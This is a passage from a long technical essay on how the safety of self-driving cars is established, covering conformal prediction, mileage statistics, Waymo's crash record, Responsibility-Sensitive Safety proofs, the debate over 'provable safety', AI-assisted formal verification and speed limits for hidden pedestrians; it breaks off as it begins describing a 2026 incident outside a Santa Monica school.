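r = q + β × (size of the change in the plan),

where β limits how far a person's path can shift for a given change in the car's controls. The size of the change itself depends on r, so the software has to solve for both together. For instance, suppose the car starts with a radius of 2 metres, the recordings show that 1 metre would have been enough, and each metre taken off the radius could move people by up to a further 0.25 metres. The next radius is then 1.2 metres, because a cut of 0.8 metres calls for a margin of 0.2.

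This method needs a valid β and a starting radius that is already safe, neither of which ordinary conformal prediction requires. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested it on a simulated pedestrian who moved away from the car, with a target of 90 per cent. The radius shrank to about 0.78 metres and the method still met the target. When they calibrated only once and did not allow for the pedestrian's reaction to the car, the share of paths inside the tube fell to nearly zero. Leaving the tube was much less dangerous than it sounds, because this pedestrian was avoiding the car, but the stated probability had become meaningless.

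The weak point is β, which relies on the assumption that a small change in the car's movement produces a proportionately small change in the person's. Someone at the kerb who is deciding whether a gap is long enough may wait if the car arrives in 4.0 seconds and cross if it arrives in 4.1. Near that threshold, a tiny change in the car's speed can change the person's position by the width of a road, and a β large enough to allow for that would be too large to be useful.

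Binny and Dixit instead assume that the feedback between car and people settles down. Their software calibrates, drives, records the new reactions and calibrates again until the radius stops changing. They prove that it will stop if each adjustment causes a smaller one in the next round. In simulations with three vehicles and a target miss rate of 10 per cent, calibrating once gave a rate of 40.4 per cent. Repeated calibration reduced this to 11.0 per cent, or 7.1 per cent when they also retrained the forecaster. Without retraining, the regions began to shift again when the process ran for longer, so it had not settled. The other vehicles were also controlled by planning programs much like the car's own, and people's reactions need not settle in the same way.

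Adaptive methods do not assume exchangeability. They widen the region after a miss and narrow it after a success. This controls only the long-run average miss rate, so months of quiet driving elsewhere can offset a run of misses at one junction. Even if every assumption holds, the failure rates tested in the two 2025 studies, 10 to 15 per cent, are about ten million times the 10⁻⁸ that Cheng and colleagues ask for.

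### Counting miles instead

Instead of forecasting, a company can also count events on the road. Suppose a fleet drives N miles without a given type of event, such as a death. If the true rate is λ events per mile and events occur independently, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λN). This falls to 5 per cent when λN is about 3, so the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate is roughly 3/N, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 3 million miles without an event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one per million miles.

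Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. Human drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car was no worse than a human driver. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take twelve and a half years to drive that far, and no developer had then logged much more than a million miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

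Showing that a self-driving car is slightly safer than human drivers takes longer still. RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles of driving to demonstrate a 20 per cent improvement in the death rate, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). The paper criticises this and similar estimates for applying a bell curve to very small numbers of crashes.

ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing in the vehicle is broken, now uses the rule of three to set a test distance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that if a hazardous event occurs before the distance is complete, engineers may have to modify the system and start a new test, depending on how severe the event was. They are not allowed to extend the old test until the average looks acceptable, because that would make it easier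 for an unsafe car to pass.

### What Waymo's miles have shown

Waymo has now driven about the distance in the 2016 calculation, but this doesn't settle the question of deaths, because the calculation applies only to a driving record with no deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and considers its mileage still too low for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

Comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles because injuries are much more common. The company compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Some of the counts here are calculated from its published percentages.

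| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Chance cannot explain the pedestrian figure. With seven events, the 95 per cent interval for the underlying number runs from about 3 to 14, and even 14 is 85 per cent below the expected 93. Among the common types of injury crash, rear-end collisions show the smallest improvement, with 88 against an expected 169, and they depend heavily on the driver behind.

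The newest peer-reviewed results from Waymo's own researchers cover 56.7 million miles and are similar. They show 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at junctions. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than the driving population as a whole and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

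The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Its researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a count of 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places and years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported an 81 per cent reduction for crashes with injuries.

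The results varied by city. Collision Repair Mag reports a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix, a reduction of 35 per cent in San Francisco, and a rate 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers in Austin. The Austin figure is almost no evidence either way, because it rests on about 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would be expected to have roughly two such crashes.

Robotaxi injury figures are lower partly because some of the cars are empty when they crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined driverless crashes from several companies and found that 52 per cent involved a car with no passengers. Among the more severe crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, against 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. Leaving out empty cars raised the driverless share to 44 per cent, so they accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Empty cars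 can't explain the fall in injured pedestrians, who are outside the car. Waymo adds that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and the airbag figures have fallen about as much as the injury figures.

Other differences are harder to remove. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that the car is better than a careful driver. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, and Waymo could not adjust it for the time of day. The company corrects for unreported injury crashes using a national estimate that may not suit every city. Only very large errors of this kind could cancel a reduction of 82 per cent, and I see no sign of them in the independent study.

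### From the average to the next encounter

The crash record does not contradict the highway experiment. At an average of 20 mph, seven injured pedestrians in 271.3 million miles is about 1.4 for every billion ten-second windows, which is lower than the 10⁻⁸ that no forecaster can certify. But a pedestrian who leaves the predicted region is hit only if she also crosses the car's path, and the car can still make a new forecast and brake, or she can jump back. Crash counts include the effects of all these after the fact, while Cheng and colleagues asked what a designer can establish beforehand about the forecast alone.

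The average still shows that, on the streets where Waymo's fleet operated and among the people who used those streets, the fleet injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers did.

The average is much weaker evidence about any one encounter, because most miles are easy. A flaw might make the car hit someone every time an officer's signal, a passing lorry and a pedestrian combine in a certain way. If that combination came up once in 50 million miles, it would account for about five of Waymo's 183 crashes. Without those five, the overall reduction would look almost the same, even though the probability of hitting the pedestrian in that situation would be one.

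Software updates also weaken the evidence. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few for each. If the fleet ran one new version for a whole quarter, about 50 million miles at its recent pace, without a death, the rule of three would still put the upper limit at 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human figure in the 2016 calculation. A serious fault would show up much sooner in common injuries. But an update that doubled the danger to pedestrians would raise the expected number of injured pedestrians only from about 1.3 a quarter to 2.6, and chance alone produces changes that large.

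Engineers don't treat each new version as a complete unknown. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher accepts that it is normally wrong to assume the system stays the same, and suggests asking how much the miles driven add to the confidence developers already had from their other precautions. Waymo likewise approves each release through separate tests and a written safety argument, then uses the crash record as a check. The strength of the claim about a new version therefore depends on those tests, which are much harder for outsiders to examine than a list of crashes.

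The record also depends on how people behaved while Waymo was collecting it, so the rate will no longer apply if pedestrians start to take advantage of the cars' caution. Deliberate crashes have no stable rate, because a person who wants to cause a crash will look for the one situation in 50 million miles that the car gets wrong.

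## Proofs of safe driving and the assumptions they rest on

A designer who cannot measure how often people do something dangerous can instead assume limits on their behavior and prove that the car is safe as long as everyone stays within them. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt at this for driving. Its central proof uses only the physics of braking. People disagree about the limits and about how much a proof is worth when real people may exceed them, but nobody seriously disputes the algebra.

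### Never causing a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no crash can ever follow it. In their opening example, a car in the middle lane of a highway, with other vehicles close by on every side, has no such action, because it has nowhere to go if the driver on its left swerves into it. The car could avoid that situation only by staying off every highway with more than two lanes, which in practice means not driving.

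They also reject a purely statistical guarantee. Human driving kills about one person per million hours, and they expect the public to demand that machines kill at a thousandth of that rate. To demonstrate this, a company would have to drive about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and repeat the test after every change to the software, because a simulator that was accurate for the old version may be wrong about the new one.

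The alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), relies on the fact that one party is usually responsible for a crash. If a driver swerves into a car that was keeping to its lane, the driver who swerved is to blame. RSS therefore aims to ensure that a self-driving car never causes a crash, though it may still be involved in one.

Responsibility in this sense differs from legal fault. Suppose a driver runs a red light while an automated car has a green light and enough room to stop. Under the RSS rule that right of way is "given, not taken", the automated car must stop, and it shares the responsibility if it drives on.

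The three researchers require any formal definition of responsibility to be both sound and useful. It is sound if, whenever the automated car is not responsible under the definition, ordinary people would agree. It is useful if a car can follow it without holding up traffic. A definition that always made the automated car responsible would be sound but not useful, because no car could drive under it.

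### The safe following distance

The simplest rule covers one car following another in the same lane. In the worked example, both cars travel at 15 m/s (about 34 mph).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | speed of the rear car | 15 m/s |
| u | speed of the front car | 15 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | highest acceleration of the rear car during its response time | 2 m/s² |
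| b | lowest rate at which the rear car then brakes | 4 m/s² |
| B | highest rate at which the front car brakes | 8 m/s² |

Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the assumption allows. The rear car does nothing about it for half a second, and in the worst case it is speeding up at that moment. It covers vρ + ½aρ², which is 7.75 metres, and reaches a speed of v + aρ, which is 16 m/s. Then it brakes and covers another (v + aρ)²/(2b), or 32 metres. So it needs 39.75 metres to stop. The front car also moves forward while it brakes, by u²/(2B), or 14.06 metres. The gap has to make up the difference:

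d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

In the example, d is 25.7 metres. If the formula gives a negative number, as it can when the front car is much faster, the required distance is zero.

This calculation compares only where the two cars stop, so the proof also has to show that they don't touch before then. RSS assumes that B is larger than b, so once the cars are at the same speed, the front car slows faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers the end.

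If the driver in front instead brakes at 10 m/s², which a car with good tyres can manage on a dry road, the front car stops after 11.25 metres. The car behind then needs a gap of 28.5 metres to avoid a collision. With a gap of only 25.7 metres, a rear car that behaves as badly as the proof allows hits the stationary car at 4.7 m/s, or about 11 mph. This doesn't disprove the theorem, which assumes that the front car brakes less hard.

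Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that B is an upper bound on reasonable behaviour, not a physical limit, and that a driver who exceeds such a bound in a dangerous situation immediately becomes responsible. Under RSS, a driver who brakes at 10 m/s² to spare a child would thus be responsible for the crash from behind. This seems to conflict with the intuition the researchers set out to formalise, that a driver hit from behind is not at fault. A regulator could avoid the problem by choosing a higher B, and the researchers want regulators to choose the numbers.

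Setting B to infinity removes the assumption about the front car's braking. The last term vanishes and the required gap becomes 39.75 metres, which is enough even if the front car hits a wall and stops instantly. But this gap is more than 50% longer than the one with the assumption. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into it, and the automated car would have to fall back each time. The braking assumption shortens the gap by 14 metres, and designers accept the risk that it is false so that the car can drive among other people.

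Within its limits, the proof holds whatever the motive of the driver in front, so someone who brakes at 8 m/s² out of spite is no more dangerous to the car behind than someone who brakes equally hard for a dog.

The rest of RSS extends this reasoning from one lane to a whole road. Two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The proper response for each car from then on depends on where the cars were just before the danger began. A car that was following another has to brake once its response time is over. Two cars that were side by side have to stop drifting towards each other. If both cars respond properly, they cannot collide, so a collision means that at least one did not, and that car is responsible under RSS.

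A driver who cuts in too closely is responsible, but the car behind still has to try to brake. The rules base the proper response on the direction of the road, not the position of the other vehicle, so a car with several others around it never gets contradictory instructions.

### Pedestrians under the same rules

RSS applies the same definitions to people on foot, with different numbers and a rule about who has priority. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority. On a fast road with a pavement, cars have priority and may assume that nobody on the pavement will suddenly run into the road. At a crossing with traffic lights, priority changes with the lights.

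Under RSS, even a car that has priority must brake and let a person pass if they step into the road while it still has room to stop. If they step out when the car is too close to stop and it hits them, RSS does not hold the car responsible. With the response time and braking of the earlier example, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs about 40 metres to stop.

Pedestrians don't follow lanes, so RSS also assumes that they can change direction only at a bounded rate and that, in an emergency, they continue in a straight line once their response time is over. A person standing still might set off in any direction, so RSS accounts for every straight line that starts where they stand.

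For this last case, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate a margin of 50 centimetres. They assume the person speeds up at 2 m/s² for half a second, covering 25 centimetres and reaching 1 m/s. The person then slows down at 2 m/s² and stops after another 25 centimetres. The car must be able to respond and brake without entering a circle of that radius around the person.

The second half of that calculation assumes that the pedestrian notices the danger and stops, but a child chasing a ball may do neither. Someone who keeps accelerating at 2 m/s² covers 2.25 metres in 1.5 seconds, more than four times the margin. On its own, the rule also allows a car to pass at speed a little more than 50 centimetres from a person standing in the street, provided that the car's braking path stays outside the circle.

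The Tempe crash shows a strength of these rules, because RSS would have required Uber's car to brake for the woman even though she had no priority there. With the response time, acceleration and braking of the worked example, the car needed about 66 metres to stop, and it was still 74 metres from her path 3.9 seconds before the impact. The car could have applied the rule without predicting where she was going, as long as it detected that someone was in the road.

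### Turning "reasonably foreseeable" into numbers

A proof of this kind needs justified values for B and for all the limits on pedestrians. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a standard for this purpose, IEEE 2846, which covers the assumptions used in automated vehicles about the *reasonably foreseeable behaviour* of other road users, meaning the range of actions that a designer is expected to allow for. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) defines an assumption as reasonably foreseeable if the behaviour is technically possible and occurs at a "credible or measurable rate".

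The standard turns this phrase into upper and lower bounds on measurable quantities. Engineers first describe a simple scenario, such as driving behind another vehicle. They then identify which of the other road user's movements could bring the two closer together, and set a limit for each. When the other road user is a vehicle ahead, only its braking matters. For a pedestrian on the pavement beside the vehicle, engineers need limits on the person's sideways speed and acceleration, how far they turn and how much they weave. For a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk, they need nine limits.

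IEEE 2846 specifies which quantities need a limit, but designers have to find the values. Certad and colleagues derived their limits from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The recordings contain 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the automated one, found every moment that matched a scenario, and stored the movements of the people and vehicles around it. The highest value in each category became the limit.

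In the 4,416 cases of people walking alongside a car, no one moved sideways faster than 0.22 m/s. In the 328 cases where a vehicle had a car behind it, the vehicle in front never braked harder than 2.01 m/s².

That second figure is about a quarter of the 8 m/s² in the RSS example. If a designer used it for B and left everything else unchanged, RSS would require a gap of only about 1.5 metres at 34 mph. (The formula above doesn't apply when the front car brakes more gently than the rear one, because the gap is then smallest while both are still moving.) If the driver ahead then braked at 8 m/s², the automated car could hit that vehicle in just over half a second. The measurement is presumably accurate, but nobody made an emergency stop on that campus during those three hours.

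Certad and colleagues offer their figures to help define a car's safety envelope and set up tests, and they warn that some of the figures rest on very few cases. Even with better data, a limit based on recorded values could still be exceeded. If the limit is the highest of 328 recorded values, the next value has about a one in 330 chance of exceeding it, as in conformal prediction, and doubling the number of recorded cases only roughly halves that chance.

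Another weakness of the limit on sideways movement is that it comes from a scenario in which the paths of the car and the pedestrian are not supposed to cross. Someone who turned off the pavement into the road would fall under the crossing scenario, which has its own limits. A car has to decide which limits apply while the person is still on the pavement, whereas an engineer can sort people into scenarios after watching the video.

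A designer could avoid relying on behavioural data by using limits that no human can exceed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention an estimate of 3.09 m/s² for the acceleration of the sprinter Usain Bolt. Someone who kept that up for three seconds would cover 14 metres, and the car in the example takes up to 4.5 seconds to stop. With that limit, the car would have to slow down for nearly everyone on the pavement. The limit used in the proof therefore has to lie between what people usually do and what they are able to do. Choosing it means deciding how much risk to impose on pedestrians and how much delay to impose on traffic, so a regulator has a better claim to set it than a manufacturer.

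### The dispute over "provable safety"

In 2024 David Manheim, a researcher on risks from AI, used RSS to argue that engineers can prove useful things about machines in the physical world. In his proposal, verified operating-system code rules out certain software faults, and measured failure rates account for sensor failures. The neural network that drives the car is too complicated to verify, so a small, verified program checks each manoeuvre the network proposes and blocks any that would break the RSS rules.

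Manheim first wrote that if others obeyed the law, such a car would have accidents only when its sensors were wrong. Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, called this obviously false. The road may be more slippery than the car estimates, or the software may misread the lanes even though every sensor works. Habryka had also thought, wrongly, that RSS left out pedestrians. After looking at the paper, he raised the better objection that RSS in effect assumes pedestrians follow its rules too, which real pedestrians don't.

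Manheim then changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions, including people who jump out in front of the car away from a crosswalk. He defended the narrower claim by arguing that no car can promise that nobody will ever run into it, and that a machine would need control over everyone else on the road to rule out all harm. He said society makes traffic safe by holding each participant to rules that limit foreseeable dangers, and RSS provides such rules for the car. Habryka answered that the relevant question is whether certain outcomes are impossible, and that "causing" is a confusing substitute. As far as he could tell, a car could drive very recklessly among pedestrians and still satisfy the formal rules if they were based on wrong assumptions about pedestrians.

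Manheim is right about what the theorem covers, and the theorem as he describes it is useful. If a company can prove that a car always keeps 25.7 metres from the vehicle ahead, it no longer has to test for a common type of crash. He also pointed out that RSS requires cars to yield to pedestrians on residential streets, so it hardly permits reckless driving.

But the Cruise crash in San Francisco supports Habryka's worry. Under RSS, the robotaxi was not responsible for hitting the pedestrian, because she landed far too close to it. With a response time set at 0.5 seconds, the rules also permit almost exactly the delay that preceded the robotaxi's first braking command. Yet the robotaxi would have avoided her if it had braked immediately. A car can therefore meet the formal standard for the first impact and still hit someone it could have avoided. Regulators who adopt such a standard would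 need to base the response time on what the machine can achieve, not on what would be excusable in a human driver.

Companies also have a commercial interest in how "cause" is defined. Mobileye has promoted its model partly as a way to protect carmakers from liability they regard as unwarranted. That doesn't make the mathematics wrong, but it is a reason for someone other than the carmakers to choose the limits.

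Another participant in the exchange objected that the checking program would either forbid so much that the car could hardly drive or allow manoeuvres that nobody could prove safe. Manheim replied that following distance and lane changes need only simple formulas, and that most of the checking consists of limiting speed. That seems right for vehicles in lanes, but around pedestrians the checker relies on the same cameras and neural networks as the rest of the car to detect them.

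Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, focused on that weakness. A controller can be cautious under uncertainty only if the perception software estimates its own uncertainty accurately. Dietterich considers this problem solved for aleatoric uncertainty, where new scenes resemble the training data. For epistemic uncertainty, the software would have to represent unfamiliar things differently from familiar ones, and he believes that nobody can guarantee this. He concluded that safety in an open world cannot be proved. The highway experiment described earlier suggests that even the aleatoric problem is less settled than he thought, at least for forecasts of rare behaviour.

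Manheim accepted Dietterich's conclusion as a general claim, but denied that it affects the narrower task of building cars that don't cause accidents. He compared this task to proving that a program contains no exploitable memory errors, which is valuable even though a fraudster can still talk an employee into revealing a password. The comparison works for the planning rules but less well for perception, because a car that hits a person it failed to recognise in the road has caused the accident by any definition.

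Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from", and measuring its progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim agreed to the name and retitled his argument. Dietterich added that safety also needs constant upkeep after the product is on the road, and that budget cuts and staff turnover in the organisation responsible are often a bigger threat than novel situations.

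Andrew Dickson made a more basic objection that year to proposals to prove that AI systems of all kinds are safe. He argued that proofs apply to symbols and rules, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check showed that certain bugs would not make the program fail, but it did not cover parachutes, winds or a broken transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place. Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. This matters in practice for cars, because a proof that assumes braking at 4 m/s² does not apply to a car with worn brake pads on ice.

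Manheim thought that Dickson had picked the most ambitious proposals and judged more modest ones by them. One of Dickson's examples was a machine that makes DNA. Proving that none of its products could harm a person would take a simulation of the whole human body, but the proposals ask only for proof of narrower properties, such as that the machine cannot make certain known pathogens. For cars, too, Manheim had claimed only a conditional result, in which engineers assume that Newton's laws hold and prove that the car will not crash in a given situation.

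That concession settles most of the disagreement about what a proof is. Dickson's objection refutes any promise that a car will never hurt people. Against a conditional guarantee, it amounts to a demand for evidence that the conditions hold for the actual car on the actual road. Engineers can gather some of that evidence by ordinary methods, such as measuring brakes and tyres. The assumptions about people are harder to check because people's behaviour can change from one moment to the next.

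### Letting the car check its own assumptions

One response is to have the car detect when an assumption fails. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) develops a suggestion from *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry) to start with the machine and identify what must be true of the environment for it to be safe.

Seshia's example is an automated car travelling at 20 m/s past a line of five slow cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. The automated car needs 40 metres to stop, so it can stop before reaching the three cars farthest ahead. The nearer two, A and B, are within its braking distance. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars about 2 metres, so cars centred in adjacent lanes are a metre apart. Seshia calculates that the automated car is safe if A moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and B at less than 0.5 m/s. The limit is lower for B because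 B has more time to drift into the automated car's path before the car reaches it.

These conditions refer only to things the car's lidar can measure, and the car can recheck them every few milliseconds without needing a theory of why a driver might pull out. Seshia requires that such an assumption be quick to check and that it fail well before the car is in danger, so that the car has time to switch to a *degraded mode*, a more cautious way of driving with a weaker guarantee. A needlessly strict assumption would cause false alarms.

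The example is sensitive to the numbers chosen. Seshia allows two seconds for the stop, but a car that brakes steadily from 20 m/s takes four seconds to stop in 40 metres, and in that time even a slower drift could bring B into the car's path. An ordinary lane change, 3 metres sideways in four or five seconds, already exceeds the limit for B, so the alarm would go off whenever B changed lanes normally. That is the right moment to brake, but it means the assumption would fail during routine driving rather than only in rare emergencies.

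Seshia found even this small calculation tedious by hand, and describes an algorithm that derives assumptions automatically. On a road divided into squares, car A has to keep car B in sight while a third car, C, may get between them. The algorithm treats B and C as opponents of A and maps every sequence of moves they could use to make A fail. It then looks for a small set of moves that, if ruled out, would break all those sequences at least one step before the failure. The algorithm assumes that B and C will not make those moves. If they do, car A hands control to its human driver.

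An algorithm that plans for opponents covers both hostile and careless drivers, but like RSS, it does not protect against moves left out of its model. It also has to list the possible positions one by one, so it does not scale to a real street, and Seshia's version used a highly simplified model of the sensors.

### When the warning comes too late

Some assumptions fail just as the danger begins. The car following at 25.7 metres detects that the driver ahead is braking at 10 m/s² only once the braking has started. By then it is too late to add the 2.8 metres that the proof required.

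The rear car may still be able to brake harder than the 4 m/s² the proof assumed. At 4.4 m/s², it stops in time even after speeding up for half a second, and most cars on a dry road can brake much harder than that. Conservative assumptions about the machine can thus make up for optimistic ones about people. But a designer should not rely on the same spare braking capacity to cover both optimistic assumptions about people and wet roads, where the car may not be able to brake harder than 4 m/s².

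An automated car can sometimes watch for an earlier sign instead. If the vehicle ahead is following a lorry much too closely, it may hit the lorry and stop faster than it could by braking. An automated car that notices this can drop back to 39.75 metres beforehand, which leaves it enough room to stop however suddenly the vehicle ahead does.

A child who runs out 10 metres ahead leaves the car much less room to brake. At 15 m/s (34 mph), the car covers 7.5 metres in its half-second response time, even if it doesn't speed up. Braking at 8 m/s² over the remaining 2.5 metres slows it only to about 30 mph. The monitor would correctly record that an assumption had failed, and engineers could use the record to correct the limits for other cars. To help that child, the car would have had to be going slower before there was anything to detect.

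The degraded mode also rests on assumptions about people. A car that responds to trouble by stopping relies on the drivers behind it to notice. That assumption failed when the Waymo car stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, and Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre was safe only if nobody was under the car. Designers therefore have to ask what each fallback requires of other people, and whether those people are likely to do it in the situation that triggered the fallback.

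### Cheaper proofs, the same assumptions

Verified code, Manheim's lowest layer, used to be the laborious part. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem showed that the labor required is falling fast. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) notes that until now such verification had been too expensive for almost everyone.

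Claude started from existing tests that try to crash a library by feeding it large numbers of inputs. It turned each test into a mathematical statement that no permitted input can cause a crash, and then wrote a proof. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on the project, gives a total of 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls into a library. Claude also found bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, fixed them and proved the fixed versions correct.

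People do not have to trust the model for this to work, because a separate program, Rocq, checked every proof. Kleppmann (2025) had foreseen a year earlier, in *Prediction*, that it wouldn't matter if an AI wrote nonsense, because the checker would reject an invalid proof and the AI would have to try again. In 2024, Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help with proving theorems, but expected little help with describing the world that the theorems are about. The forecast about proving theorems has come true faster than most people expected.

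"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars", the paper that introduced RSS, raises the concern that every changed line of code creates a new system that someone has to validate again. If an AI can redo the proofs overnight, a car company can verify its braking rules and checking program with each release, and rerun the proofs for several values of B to see how much road space each would require. The neural networks that detect people and predict their movements remain outside such proofs, because nobody has a precise statement of what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

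The guarantees in the Anthropic project hold only for the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in each proof, and so far only for programs that do one thing at a time on a simulated computer. Even in pure software, bugs tend to turn up just outside what has been proved. The programming blog kirancodes.me describes a file-compression program whose core had machine-checked proofs, but which a 156-byte file could still crash. The file's header listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes, and the program tried to reserve that much memory because the code that reads the header had never been verified.

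A proof that a compression program is correct can cover the file header, because the file format has a written definition. No such definition exists for how people outside a car behave. Claude could prove that driving software computes the following distance correctly for every pair of speeds, but the engineers would still have to supply an assumption about how hard the driver in front will brake.

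## Planning for people who cannot yet be seen

A car can allow for people it has not detected yet only by working out where they could be.

### Everywhere a person could be

A forecaster estimates where a pedestrian will probably go. A worst-case planner instead computes the *reachable set*, which contains every position she could occupy at a given moment without exceeding an assumed top speed. If the sensors locate her with an error of at most e and she moves no faster than w, her reachable set after t seconds is a circle of radius

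r = e + wt

around her measured position. It makes no difference how likely she is to cross. The 50-centimetre circle that RSS uses for someone standing still is a reachable set as well, with the added assumption that the person soon notices the danger and stops.

At 2 m/s, a very brisk walk, the circle's radius reaches 10 metres after five seconds, enough to cover an ordinary street and both pavements. A car that had to keep its whole route clear of such circles could never set off, so the planner checks only as far ahead as the car needs to stop. Many times a second, it proposes a short move forward followed by an emergency stop, and checks that the car would not enter anyone's reachable set while still moving. The car makes the move if the plan passes, and otherwise carries out the emergency stop that passed in the previous round.

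The car therefore always has a checked stop available, and while it is moving it cannot hit anyone who goes no faster than the assumed speed. At 25 mph, a car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² stops after 1.6 seconds, when the circle is only about 3 metres in radius. Someone can still walk into the car once it has stopped, but that rarely hurts anybody.

### A hidden person at every edge

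*Occlusion* occurs when something blocks the sensors' view of a person or object. The planner then has no measured position to draw a circle around, so it traces the edge of what the sensors can see, such as the front corner of a parked van, and assumes that somebody is just behind it and about to come out. It drops this assumption only when the sensors show that the space is empty. Earlier sensor readings also limit where a hidden person could be. If the gap between two vans was empty half a second ago, nobody moving at 2 m/s can have got more than a metre into it since.

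Suppose the hidden person could step into the car's path at a distance d ahead. With a response time of ρ and a braking rate of a, the car stops in time if

vρ + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = −aρ + √(a²ρ² + 2ad).

The table assumes braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, and a response time of 0.2 seconds.

| Distance to the hidden person | Highest safe speed | Time to drive a mile |
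|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 24.9 mph | 2.4 minutes |
| 4 m | 14.7 mph | 4.1 minutes |
| 2 m | 9.6 mph | 6.3 minutes |
| 1 m | 6.1 mph | 9.9 minutes |

On a street lined with parked cars, a driver travelling at the 25 mph limit is relying on nobody stepping out within 10 metres. To be able to stop for someone 2 metres ahead, a car would have to travel at less than 10 mph, and most cyclists would overtake it. For someone 1 metre ahead, it would have to slow to a jogging pace. If rain limits braking to 4 m/s², the safe speed for someone stepping out 4 metres ahead falls from 14.7 to 11 mph.

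Taken literally, the rule is stricter still, because a car driving past a row of parked vehicles comes arbitrarily close to every gap between them. As d shrinks to zero, so does the permitted speed. The way out is to count the time that the hidden person needs to reach the car's path. Say a child comes into view level with the outer side of the parked cars, at a sideways distance c from the path, and runs at speed w. She reaches the path after c/w seconds. A car that is very close will have driven past by then, and a car far away can stop. In the hardest case, the car would arrive at the same moment as the child, at a distance of vc/w. Setting this equal to the stopping distance gives

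v = 2a(c/w − ρ).

If a child runs at 3 m/s, the car can go no faster than 4.8 mph with 1 metre of clearance, or 16.7 mph with 2 metres. Halving the response time to 0.1 seconds would raise the 1-metre limit only to 8.4 mph, so an extra metre of clearance helps more than much faster reactions. The formula doesn't cover a child who runs into the side of a car that is already passing, and many residential streets are too narrow for a car to move over by a metre.

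Drivers make this sort of trade-off intuitively, one street at a time. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) give the example of a crosswalk with limited visibility, where slowing down protects pedestrians but holds up traffic. They point out that the designers of an automated vehicle have to make this choice systematically for every vehicle. A single setting for w or c then determines how fast thousands of cars pass every school in a city.

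### The child on 24th Street

At about 8:30 a.m. on Friday 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car, now empty, turned left and drove north along 24th Street. Five vehicles were queueing in the opposite lane at the stop sign for the junction the Waymo had just left.

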